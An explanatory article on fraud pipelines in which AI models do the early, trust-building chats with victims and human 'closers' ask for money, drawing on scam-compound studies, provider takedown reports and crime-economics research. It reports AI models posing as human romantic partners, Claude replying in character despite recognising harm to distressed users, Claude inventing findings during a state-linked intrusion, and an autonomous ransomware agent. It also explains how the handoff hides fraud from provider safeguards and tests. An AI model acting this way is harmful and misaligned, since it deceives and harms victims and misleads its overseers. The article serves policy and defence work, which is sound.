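# Human-AI handoff pipelines in fraud and other misuse: does the human step limit the harm or multiply it?

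## What a handoff pipeline is

A handoff pipeline is a process in which an AI model handles most cases, or the early steps of every case, and passes selected ones to a person. In customer service, for example, many companies use a chatbot to answer routine questions and transfer the harder ones to staff. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to hold a written conversation. Fraudsters use them too, and at least one criminal operation has had a chatbot handle the early conversation with victims before people took over. Some argue that the human step limits the harm, because skilled fraudsters are few and each can deal with only so many victims. Others argue that dividing the work this way lets those few reach many more victims, and that the danger is hidden from anyone who tests the model by itself.

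The clearest example is the romance-baiting scam, in which scammers build a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Its older name, pig butchering, comes from a Chinese criminal term for fattening a pig before slaughter. AARP, an American organisation for older people, considers that name crude, and INTERPOL uses "romance baiting".

### One case in three stages

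*Unveiling the Dark Side of Romance* (West, 2024), written by a Californian prosecutor, describes the case of a 32-year-old woman under the name Katie. On a dating app she matched with "Ethan", supposedly an international businessman living in California. He moved the chat to WhatsApp, and within days she was spending hours texting with him. He avoided phone calls and gave reasons she accepted. He sent pictures of expensive meals, called her "honey" and asked about her troubles. She resisted his first offer to help her invest in cryptocurrency, but when he raised it again after gaining her trust, she put in $1,000. The money passed through a real exchange to a fictitious trading platform, whose dashboard showed enormous gains, so she put in more. When she tried to withdraw, she was told she first had to pay a 24 per cent tax with new money, and then a "security verification fee". Katie borrowed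 from online lenders, relatives and friends, and lost over $130,000.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia. They divide the fraud into contact (Hook), trust-building (Line) and extraction (Sinker). In Katie's case, contact was the match and the move to WhatsApp, trust-building was the long run of messages that followed, and extraction ran from the first $1,000 to the last invented fee. Contact and trust-building make up the front stage, the high-volume early work. Extraction is the closing stage, the short, decisive part in which the fraudster asks the target to pay or commit. A closer is the person who takes over for this stage.

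West does not say who wrote Ethan's messages or whether one person wrote them all. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers handle the early conversation and must pass the victim to senior staff once they have won the victim's trust. If Ethan's operation worked the same way, Katie would have been passed on at about the time of the first $1,000. A language model could have written nearly everything before that point, because the work was text and followed a routine. West describes playbooks with chapters for different kinds of victim, such as a young software engineer or a divorced mother of 50. Ethan's dislike of the telephone would also have suited a chatbot, as it suited a worker who looked nothing like his photographs. The work became less routine after the first payment, when someone had to guide a nervous beginner through unfamiliar transactions, judge how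 much more she could raise, and keep her paying when the withdrawals failed.

The stages overlap, though. Ethan sent more romantic messages while Katie was investing, so whoever handled the money also had to keep up the romance or leave it to someone else. He also first mentioned cryptocurrency too early, and an operation that splits the work can likewise hand over a case at the wrong time. The deferral rule determines which cases the model keeps and which go to a person. The name comes from machine-learning research, where the rule usually compares the model's expected error with the person's.

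### Three ways to divide the work

In most documented criminal use of language models, a person runs the conversation and uses the model as an aid, so there is no handoff from model to person. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, whose users had ChatGPT translate and write short comments for a romance and investment fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that members of a Cambodian network used ChatGPT to support fake personas, translate messages to targets and forge documents across investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes.

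An AI aid can let one worker hold many more conversations. The Associated Press investigation *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) centres on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers delivered to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. Software built on American AI models increased the number of people he could talk to, but he stayed involved in every conversation. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in one month, or over 1,600 a day. He can have sent most of them little more than an opening message, so the number of chats per shift is a better guide to how many relationships he could maintain.

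In a handoff pipeline, the model itself talks with the target up to some point. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one called "Date Bait", a fraud aimed at young men in Indonesia. Advertisements for a fictitious dating agency led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where human operators and automated messages together kept playing the receptionist. Once the man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last.

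Date Bait doesn't fit the definition neatly. The chatbot's deferral rule seems to have been very loose, since a man who answered the menu went through to Telegram. People and automation shared the middle of the process, and the mentors, who were the closers, also used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. It was a romance and task scam, with no fake investment. The scammers' own messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

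Software that could support such a pipeline has been on sale. In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) examined software that scam workers in the Philippines and Myanmar had used. One product combined AI-generated replies with a system for tracking targets and passing them from one scammer to another, similar to the systems legitimate sales teams use to follow customers. These features would suit a handoff pipeline, but they would equally suit human scammers passing victims to one another, so we cannot tell from them which of the two any buyer was running.

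In the remaining arrangement, a person supervises a model that does everything, including asking for money. Gressel and colleagues heard of automated first contact, but of no operation in which a model handled all of the trust-building, let alone the whole fraud. The closest case was their own experiment, in which a program chatted over WhatsApp for seven days with 22 volunteers who believed they were talking to a person. On the last day, it asked each volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. Researchers watched the chats and could stop them.

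These arrangements differ in what happens when the person is removed. If the model is an aid, the conversation stops. In a handoff pipeline, conversations continue and new ones start, but nobody turns them into money. If the person only supervises, the fraud continues unwatched.

### Overseers and workers

The phrase "human in the loop", which often reassures people who write about AI safety, covers two quite different roles. One is human oversight, in which a person can check or stop a system on behalf of those it could harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The other role is completing the system's task, and a closer is a human in the loop only in this sense.

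The experiment by Gressel and colleagues had true overseers, people with both the power to stop the program and a duty to the volunteers. Staff screened the volunteers for distress before the study, software scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. A moderate alarm would have paused the chats, and the volunteer would have received a phone call the same day with an offer to withdraw. A severe alarm would have ended the session. Neither occurred.

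Scam operations also monitor their conversations. The software that Di Girolamo examined reports on each worker's performance and tracks emotional shifts in the target's replies, probably so that managers can judge whether the worker is succeeding. Researchers in the experiment had much the same information about how the target felt, but they would have stepped in to protect a volunteer who was becoming distressed, whereas a scam manager who sees a victim becoming attached has a reason to continue.

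This is why workers in the pipeline, as it is designed, do not protect victims. Oversight requires both the power to stop the process and a reason to use that power for the victim's sake, and the operation is set up so that no worker has both. Junior workers may have the reason but not the power. Many are themselves victims of trafficking, and Di Girolamo cites reports that workers were tortured and punished for missing quotas or refusing to target certain people. Closers presumably have more freedom to drop a case, but their reason for doing so is commercial. In Date Bait, going by the messages that OpenAI saw, the scammers blocked a victim only after he had sent as much as he could.

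People can still slow such an operation down, even if they don't mean to protect the victims. They need sleep, training and housing, they make mistakes, and police can find a building full of them. Some also become witnesses. Koorimannil carried records out to journalists, and former workers told researchers how the compounds run. An operator who replaced the workers with something cheaper or less conspicuous would also remove these obstacles. A safeguard that regulators or engineers build in to protect victims is at least meant to remain after such a change.

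### What the two sides dispute

Much of the evidence can support either view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the criminals and propagandists the company had banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. People who think the human step limits the harm find this reassuring, because the model improves an existing operation while humans still set its pace. The same finding worries those who think the handoff multiplies the harm. Romance-baiting operations already pass victims from junior to senior staff, so a model can take over the junior work without anyone having to redesign the scam. The two sides differ on four questions.

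*Are skilled people the scarce input?* Human capacity is the share of cases that the available people can take, and throughput is the number of cases an operation completes in a given time. Suppose 1,000 conversations a month reach the point where a closer could step in, and the closers can take 20. Human capacity is 2 per cent. If a model raises the 1,000 to 10,000 and the number of closers stays the same, human capacity falls to 0.2 per cent and throughput remains 20. Losses can still grow, because the operation can now choose its 20 victims from ten times as many people and pick the richest or the most trusting. Now suppose the closers could have taken 200 a month, but only 20 victims a month were ready for them. The front stage was then the limit, and the same model could raise throughput as much as tenfold with no new closers.

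A handoff can lose the target's trust. Katie trusted Ethan, and a closer who took over his name would have had to know everything she had told him and write as he wrote. A change of manner might have alarmed her. Date Bait openly introduced the mentor as a new character, so nobody had to imitate the receptionist, but the target had to trust a stranger just as the requests for money began. If many victims drop out at that point, the operation loses much of what it gained from the model. OpenAI doesn't report how many men left between the receptionist and the mentor.

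*Will the human step last?* Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that extraction was too important to risk on automation, because an error there could waste weeks of work. The researchers expect it to stay in human hands, yet the same paper describes full automation as inevitable. Both forecasts could be right if the human step lasts for some years but not forever, though the paper gives no dates for either. It also reports that cost was the main obstacle to automation, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The interviews ended in 2025, and model prices and abilities change quickly, so a limit that depends on them could change quickly too.

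A standalone evaluation measures what a model does by itself, with no person completing or selecting its work. If a model fails to extract money in such a test, the result is informative about a novice who has nobody to hand over to, but much less so about a syndicate that employs closers to ask for the money. For the syndicate, the test should measure uplift, meaning how much more a person or group achieves with a model than with the tools they had before, and that requires including people in the test. A model's provider can also miss the harm. Gressel and colleagues warn that if a person handles the extraction, the provider may see only friendly conversation. OpenAI could follow Date Bait through to the final payment largely because the closers kept pasting their messages into ChatGPT. Had they written those messages themselves, OpenAI would have seen most cases only up to the point where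 a man came to trust a receptionist.

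## The case that needing people limits the harm

The idea that the need for human labour limits online crime is older than language models and comes largely from Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, who worked at Microsoft. They asked why most internet users come to no harm each year even though many neglect basic precautions. They argued that criminals have costs too, so many attacks that would work technically would lose money. Neither was writing about handoff pipelines, but the labour of a closer who must talk to every victim is the kind of cost they had in mind.

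### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley distinguished scalable attacks from targeted ones. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so reaching twice as many people costs about twice as much. A targeted attacker therefore reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it by choosing victims who are worth more than average, which is possible only if the attacker can see from outside who is wealthy. Herley concluded that targeted attacks are rarely profitable unless each victim promises a large gain.

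Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth, so people with bad passwords usually come to no harm.

In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley applied the distinction to the "Nigerian" or 419 scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. The scam starts as spam, which scales, but once people reply, it turns into one-to-one manipulation, which doesn't. On this view, a handoff pipeline has a similar limit. The model can scale first contact and trust-building, but if each payment still needs a closer's attention, the number of payments can grow only about as fast as the closers' available time.

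How much protection this gives depends on how much money scammers can take from each victim. Herley's condition for a sustainable attack is that the average gain, counting failures, exceeds the cost. Katie lost over $130,000, which would pay for many hours of a closer's time. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will run an advance-fee scam, cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. An attack that doesn't scale in Herley's sense can still become very large if someone keeps adding people.

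### Why scammers mention Nigeria

Herley argues that the work of talking to people also explains why advance-fee emails are so unconvincing. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he noted that 51 per cent of the scam emails on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned some other West African country, although many readers already associated Nigeria with scams. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes a lot of work, much of it wasted on people who become suspicious and never pay, whom Herley calls false positives. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the few who answer are worth the scammer's time. A more plausible email would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

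The reasoning rests on a simple model. Suppose that a person who pays brings in a net gain G, and that pursuing a person who doesn't pay wastes a cost C. The scammer can't see in advance who will pay but can make a guess, and should pursue someone only if

(chance of paying) × G > (chance of not paying) × C.

If the gain is nine times the cost, anyone with a better than 1 in 10 chance of paying is worth pursuing. Herley then worked out how many victims a scammer with fairly good judgement would find, meaning one who, given a person who would pay and a person who wouldn't, ranks them correctly 90 per cent of the time. Where one person in ten would pay, the scammer should pursue 82 per cent of the potential payers. Where only one in a hundred would, the figure drops to 34 per cent, because payers are harder to pick out among so many others. The tenfold fall in potential victims therefore produces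 a 24-fold fall in actual ones.

The first two rows below give Herley's examples as numbers for a population of 100,000. The third row uses the same formula with one-tenth of the cost.

| People who would pay if pursued | Gain divided by cost | Victims | People pursued who never pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 8,180 | 16,400 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 340 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 800 | 16,700 |

A scammer with little money is even worse off. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of running out before finding a victim, even if the scheme would be very profitable in the long run.

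Herley had no evidence from scammers about why they chose their wording. The count of emails fits his explanation, but it would also fit scammers copying one another's scripts. The arithmetic doesn't depend on their reasons, since false positives cost money whether or not scammers word their emails to avoid them.

### When answering a reply becomes cheap

The third row of the table is the best reply to Herley. In his model, C is mostly the cost of conversation, which a language model lowers. At a tenth of the cost, anyone with a better than 1 in 90 chance of paying is worth pursuing. The number of victims more than doubles, and the number of people the operation talks to without success rises about thirteenfold. The poor scammer benefits too. At 20 cents an attempt, $10,000 pays for 50,000 attempts, and with the same success rate the risk of finding no victims nearly disappears. Herley himself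 saw that an attacker who pays nothing for false positives has little reason for restraint, and he thought spam came close to this.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied the point to chatbots in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that scams run by humans are limited by the labour of persuading people who reply, not by the number of replies. A model would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, with less need for absurd stories to drive away sceptics. Manish Goregaokar, a guest on the podcast Complex Systems, similarly concluded in *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.* that people who felt safe because they would never believe a Nigerian prince should expect more sophisticated cons.

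There is experimental evidence for this in spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive email tailored to its recipient. Herley classed it as non-scalable because somebody has to research each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that fully automated emails succeeded 54 per cent of the time, the same rate as emails from human experts. Adding a person to help the model raised the rate only to 56 per cent, and the study estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Herley's classification no longer holds for this attack. But the experiment covered a much shorter task than romance fraud, in which someone has to keep a stranger's trust for weeks and then talk them into an investment.

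Models may also reduce the work of choosing targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes how an attacker who had broken into someone's computer could use a model to study the owner's conversations and pick out the contacts who seemed easiest to deceive. The paper presents this as technically feasible but untested, because there was no realistic and ethical way to test it.

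Part of Herley's argument still applies to a handoff pipeline. The operation wastes little on a person who loses interest after three days, because only the model has spent time on them. But a person who reaches the closer and then refuses to pay still takes up human time, and Herley counted people who drop out at the last moment among the expensive false positives. The deferral rule therefore has to filter these people out, as the absurd email used to. It has more to go on, since a week of messages reveals far more about someone's money and credulity than one reply to an email. But a criminal also needs many known victims to learn what a victim looks like, and Herley pointed out that these are hardest to find where victims are rare. Longer chats alone don't solve this, because the operation learns who will pay only when somebody asks for money.

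Herley also suggested turning false positives into a defence, by giving criminals plausible targets who will never pay. SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* reports on a researcher, Mirian, whose AI personas pose as victims. Her team tracked over 1,000 conversations with scammers, which lasted seven or eight days on average. These conversations waste the criminals' labour if people run the scam, but if a chatbot runs the front stage, they waste little of it until the fake victim reaches a human closer.

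### People who must be found and trusted

Hiring people creates risks as well as costs for a criminal operator. The operator has to recruit closers, house or pay them, and trust them with money and knowledge of the operation. They may steal from the operator, join a rival or talk to the police. Some give themselves away. OpenAI found that individual users in the Date Bait network had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and stated their occupation as "scammer".

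People who can carry out every stage of a fraud also seem to be rare. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined 50,761 accounts in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. They sorted the communities into six stages, from hacking tools to money laundering. About 72 per cent of the accounts had posted in only one stage. Only 89 had posted in all three of the later stages (forged identities, attacks on banks and laundering) and in at least one earlier stage. The researchers suggest that police could cause the most disruption by targeting these well-connected accounts. But posting about a crime is different from committing it, and an organised group can hire a specialist for each job.

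A handoff pipeline weakens this argument because it removes the junior workers, who have the most reason to escape and talk, and keeps the closers, who are fewer and presumably have more to lose by talking. But the operation would also depend more on each remaining closer, so a single arrest could cost it a larger share of its income. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the operation can train a new closer. The scam compounds grew to their present size despite all these risks, which suggests that needing people slows such operations but doesn't firmly limit their size.

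### What Article 14 presupposes

AI law also seems to support this case, because it treats a human step as protection. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

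Almost everything on the list is an ability, and a good closer would have most of them. The closer knows where the chatbot is weak, reads its conversations critically, takes over when it blunders and can end a chat at any time, and all of these skills help to get the victim's money. Under the Act, the overseer's purpose comes from the surrounding arrangements. An identifiable company builds or uses the system, answers to a regulator, and must arrange oversight for the sake of the people the system affects. A criminal group has the skilled person but none of these arrangements.

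The article also assumes that a conscientious person would want to prevent the harm. In a fraud the harm is intended, and the errors a closer corrects might have saved the victim. For example, the victim may become suspicious if the chatbot forgets what it said yesterday, and a closer who explains the lapse away makes the fraud more dangerous. Even a worker able and willing to protect the victim would not fully meet the article's premises, because nobody would hold that worker responsible for doing so. A bank employee who questions a customer's unusual transfer fits the premises much better, but that employee is not part of the operation.

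Article 14 assumes that human involvement limits harm, and these points are a reason not to extend that assumption to closers. They are not a criticism of the article itself, which covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring.

### Advertising, mules and laundering

Some people accept that models make conversation easy to produce but doubt that this matters much, because they think something else limits the harm. OpenAI came close to this position in February 2026, when it reviewed the scams and propaganda campaigns it had recently disrupted and judged that AI-generated content did not appear to have been the decisive factor on its own. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably explained much of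 the difference. In Date Bait, targeted advertising seems to have been a key driver of engagement. OpenAI also thought that a scam's distribution method plays a significant role in its success, however much AI it uses.

The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI calls its own material fragmentary, the contrast in views comes from a propaganda campaign, and the company sells the technology whose importance it is playing down. Distribution also determines how many people enter the front stage, but the work of building trust begins after that, so we can't use a finding about posts and advertisements to estimate how much of that work a model saves. A fraud that earns more from each reply can also afford more advertising and so reach more people.

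In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley argued that the main bottleneck in online bank fraud was recruiting mules, not stealing passwords. Mules receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method, often without knowing that they are helping a thief. Thieves need mules because banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer once they discover it. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) adds that American rules guarantee customers their money back, so the loss tends to fall on the mule. By Herley's account, a mule can be used for only one or two transfers, which would explain why stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances they unlock.

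Romance-baiting scams avoid much of this difficulty. Katie sent the money herself through a real cryptocurrency exchange, so the criminals didn't need her password or a mule to empty her account. They still had to launder the proceeds. On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found that posts about laundering drew a median of four comments, more than posts about any other stage. Laundering problems may need more discussion because each case is different and mistakes are expensive, but the researchers couldn't rule out that a small community simply replies more. If laundering is what limits these operations, neither a chatbot nor an extra closer would raise their income by much.

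### How far offenders have taken up AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found little disruption of the cybercrime economy up to mid-2026, although criminals should be adopting AI models eagerly if labour is what holds fraud back and models can supply it. The paper drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and its main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic". AI had made the most difference where automation was already common: social media bots, websites designed to climb search rankings, and some romance scams. Even there, forum members described a good deal of tedious human work, and some thought the flood of chatbots was making conversation with a real person more valuable.

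The Dread study gives similar evidence. Sundriyal and colleagues counted 1,102 mentions of generative AI among 373,024 posts and comments, and only eight of these were in the communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money. Those communities are small, but at the forum's average rate they would have produced about 52 mentions. Generative AI first came up in the banking community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community after 27 months.

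The eight mentions are not direct evidence about closers, because neither community is about persuading a victim to pay. The researchers also could not tell whether AI is of little use in the later stages, is arriving late, or is used there by people who don't discuss it on a forum. Hughes and colleagues similarly leave out the groups that run scam compounds, because they studied forums that anyone can join and set serious organised crime aside. They also report that AI has been used far more to produce convincing approach emails and conversations, which is front-stage work, than for anything on the hacking side. Their findings are good evidence that AI has not transformed the ordinary cybercrime forum, but for romance-baiting the better evidence comes from inside the compounds.

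## The case that the handoff multiplies the harm

Gressel and colleagues reconstructed the structure of a scam-compound division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87 per cent of them worked on making first contact with victims and building trust, while the other 13 per cent extracted the money and ran everything else. If a model can do the work of the 87 per cent, the remaining people might defraud many more victims without becoming any better at it.

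### Trust first, money later

Yisroel Mirsky, a computer scientist at Ben Gurion University who worked on that study, explained the argument to WIRED. He described a scam in which models run the whole first stage at scale, until each victim trusts the persona deeply (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). A human scammer then takes over, and Mirsky said "this completely bypasses any vendor safeguards", meaning those of the company that provides the model.

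Mirsky argues that a model can do the work of gaining a victim's trust, since it only has to be friendly, attentive and fairly consistent for some weeks. In the seven-day trial by Gressel's team, volunteers trusted the model more than they trusted its human counterpart. Mirsky also argues that the handoff conceals the fraud, because the model's provider sees only small talk and affection if a person asks for the money elsewhere.

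Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which a Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and filled them mostly with personas run by Anthropic's model, Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 users and roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nobody reading a single exchange could have seen the deception or how the studio made its money. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude did identify the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

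The concealment is not complete, though. Anthropic found this network and banned its accounts, so a provider can notice a fraud without recognising it in any one conversation. The closers in Date Bait exposed the fraud themselves by using ChatGPT to write their demands for money. Anthropic also told Greenberg that it now runs a romance-scam test before every launch, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97 per cent of the simulated conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably applies to whole scams, including the appeal to invest, rather than to the friendly phase they had studied. If they are right, a model could score well on the test and still be useful to a syndicate that leaves the appeal to a person.

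### How much the same staff could gain

A simple calculation shows how much labour might be saved. It is illustrative, because it applies one division's staffing to an operation that nobody has observed.

Suppose that a share *s* of the labour on an average case lies in the front stage, and that a model takes over all of it. Each case then needs only 1 − *s* as much human labour as before, so the same staff can handle

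1 / (1 − *s*)

times as many cases. With *s* = 0.87, this is 1 / 0.13, or about 7.7 times. Computer scientists use the same formula, a limiting case of Amdahl's law, to work out the most a program can gain when only one part of it runs faster.

Some victims may drop out at the handover. If the share who pay halves once a stranger replaces the model, 7.7 times as many cases still produce 3.8 times as many paying victims. The operation would do worse than before only if the handover drove away more than 87 per cent of the victims who would otherwise have paid. Existing compounds already pass victims from junior to senior staff, so their present success rate reflects any losses from that change of writer. The calculation should therefore include only the additional loss from switching from a model to a person.

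The argument is weakest where it assumes that "the same staff" could handle 7.7 times as many cases. In a division of 300, about 261 people work in the front stage and 39 do the rest. All 261 would have to move into the work of the 39, which means almost seven newcomers for every experienced person. Gressel and colleagues found that playbooks and scripts let inexperienced people start front-stage work quickly, but that syndicates reserve extraction for their most skilled staff. If an operation can't add closers and its existing closers are always busy, its throughput doesn't rise.

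| Assumption | Paying victims compared with before |
|---|---|
| All staff can move to the remaining work | 7.7 times |
| The same, but people still do a tenth of the front-stage work | 4.6 times |
| The same as the top row, but the handover halves success | 3.8 times |
| No new closers, and the present ones were busy half the time | up to 2 times |
| No new closers, and the present ones were busy all the time | 1 time |

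The second row matters because a model is unlikely to take over every front-stage task. A person may still have to appear on a video call or repair a conversation that has gone wrong. Even if people do only a tenth of the front-stage work, the gain shrinks by about two-fifths, because so little other human work remains.

The formula also assumes that all of the remaining 13 per cent of labour grows with the number of victims, so the true multiple could be higher or lower than 7.7. In the Myanmar division, that 13 per cent included upper management, money launderers and technical staff as well as closers. Some of their work hardly grows with each new victim. For example, one fake investment site can serve many victims, and a trafficking victim told the researchers that a copy with its source code cost a little over $200. Suppose that closing takes 5 per cent of the labour and the other 8 per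 cent stays fixed. The operation could then put 92 per cent of its staff on closing, up from 5 per cent, and handle about 18 times as many cases. Laundering could instead lower the multiple, because every additional payment has to pass through it.

### What an operation gains when closers are scarce

An operation in the bottom row of the table can still benefit by dismissing most of its front-stage workers, although this may save less than it seems. Trafficked labour is cheap, and Mirsky told Greenberg that syndicates also collect ransoms for releasing the workers. "It may be that they don't yet feel forced to automate", he said.

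Choosing victims who would lose more money could increase the harm more. The Date Bait network already had the information to do this. According to OpenAI, the scammers used ChatGPT to produce daily reports that listed each victim's status, assigned staff and "kill" value, an estimate of how much the scammers could take in a final payment. If closers used such a list to switch from victims who would lose $10,000 each to the same number who would lose $50,000 each, total losses would rise fivefold. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of the harm when closers' capacity is the limit.

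Closers can use models too. The mentors in Date Bait had ChatGPT translate their messages, so they didn't need to write well in Indonesian, which presumably made it easier to find people for the job. If a model halved the time a closer spends on each victim, the figure in the bottom row of the table would rise from 1 to 2 with no new staff. But a syndicate that used a commercial model for this would lose some of the concealment in Mirsky's argument, because the model's provider would receive the requests for money.

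There is little evidence of what operations actually gain. INTERPOL (2026) put AI-enhanced fraud at 4.5 times the profitability of traditional methods. That figure falls within the table's range, but it measures profit rather than victims and covers many uses of AI, so it can't confirm the calculation. On the criminal forums Hughes and colleagues studied, only a fraction of the members who discussed automated romance fraud seemed to earn a sustainable income from it, and those who did put in considerable effort and resources. The same was true of earlier tools for automating this kind of fraud. However, these are small operators without a compound's closers or launderers, and the argument about handoffs is strongest for organisations that already have both.

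### Whether software will replace the closer too

Some people go further and think the handoff is temporary. They expect that models will soon handle the request for money as well, which would remove the limit in the bottom row of the table. INTERPOL said in its March 2026 announcement that "agentic" AI systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can already plan and execute complete fraud campaigns, but it gave no example of such a campaign.

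Gressel and colleagues also forecast full automation. They expect syndicates to copy any rival that increases its profits this way, police pressure on the compounds to make forced labour harder to sustain, and the price of running models to keep falling. Erin West, the former prosecutor who described Katie's case, told Greenberg that scammers could work from "somebody's two-bedroom apartment" instead of a compound that investigators can see.

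These are good reasons to expect fewer front-stage workers, but weaker reasons to expect closers to disappear. Housing, guarding and hiding 261 people is a serious burden for a criminal group, but the few closers among the other 39 might need no more space than West's apartment. Closers' mistakes also do the most damage. Showing that software will replace them requires evidence that a model can do their work about as well.

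Much of the evidence cited comes from hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort.

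People chose the targets and then gave approval at a few points. They decided whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic names these kinds of decision but doesn't count how many each intrusion required. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on stolen data and a person five to twenty minutes.

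These figures show how little human attention an intrusion can need, but they can't be used to estimate how many more intrusions the group could carry out. In the formula, *s* is the share of human labour that the model replaces, whereas Anthropic estimated how Claude and the operators divided the work once Claude was doing most of it. An hour of Claude's time might replace a week of a specialist's work, or none if no specialist would have bothered to do it. Putting a share of 80 to 90 per cent into the formula would give a multiplier of 5 to 10, and the minutes would give a larger one, but neither would be a reliable estimate.

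By 2026 this way of working had spread. Anthropic's later report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. The attackers ranged from state services to lone individuals. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of a theft that affected more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, a Russian espionage operation, people stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

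Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical, so we can't use them to estimate how common such operations are. But they show how quickly the human share of a skilled criminal task can shrink. In November 2025 the company called its case the first documented one of its kind, and less than a year later it reported seeing the same approach in every class of attacker it had investigated.

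### From breaking in to getting paid

Hacking suits automation partly because a machine can check the results, for example by testing whether a stolen password opens an account. In the 2025 operation, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But checking was possible, and after a failed attempt the attackers could usually try something else.

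A closer has no such test before asking for money. An affectionate reply may come from a victim who is ready to invest or from one who has grown suspicious and is playing along. A model that asks too soon may lose the victim and waste weeks of conversation. The operators in Anthropic's cases mostly approved work that Claude had prepared, which took minutes, whereas a closer has to do the persuading. A model may need little supervision to search a network and still be unable to talk a frightened person into a second payment.

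A machine can check whether a payment has arrived as easily as whether a password works, but the result comes later and each failed attempt may lose a victim. This is a serious problem for an operation with 20 promising victims a month. It is less serious for one with 2,000, which can lose some of them while it learns which approaches work, so automating the front stage could supply the trials needed to automate the closing. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that the human closer's advantage is permanent.

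AI-assisted hackers have had mixed results when trying to make money. In July 2026 Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, discussed two hackers, one of whom, working from Ethiopia, had attacked at least 14 companies. AI helped both break in, but they struggled to turn their access into cash. The same article describes JADEPUFFER, a piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to release them). The security firm Sysdig considered it the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent, and according to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) the agent carried out the intrusion on its own once someone had launched it. The agent was much less competent at extortion. It kept no keys, so nobody could have unlocked the files even after a payment, and its ransom note gave a payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation.

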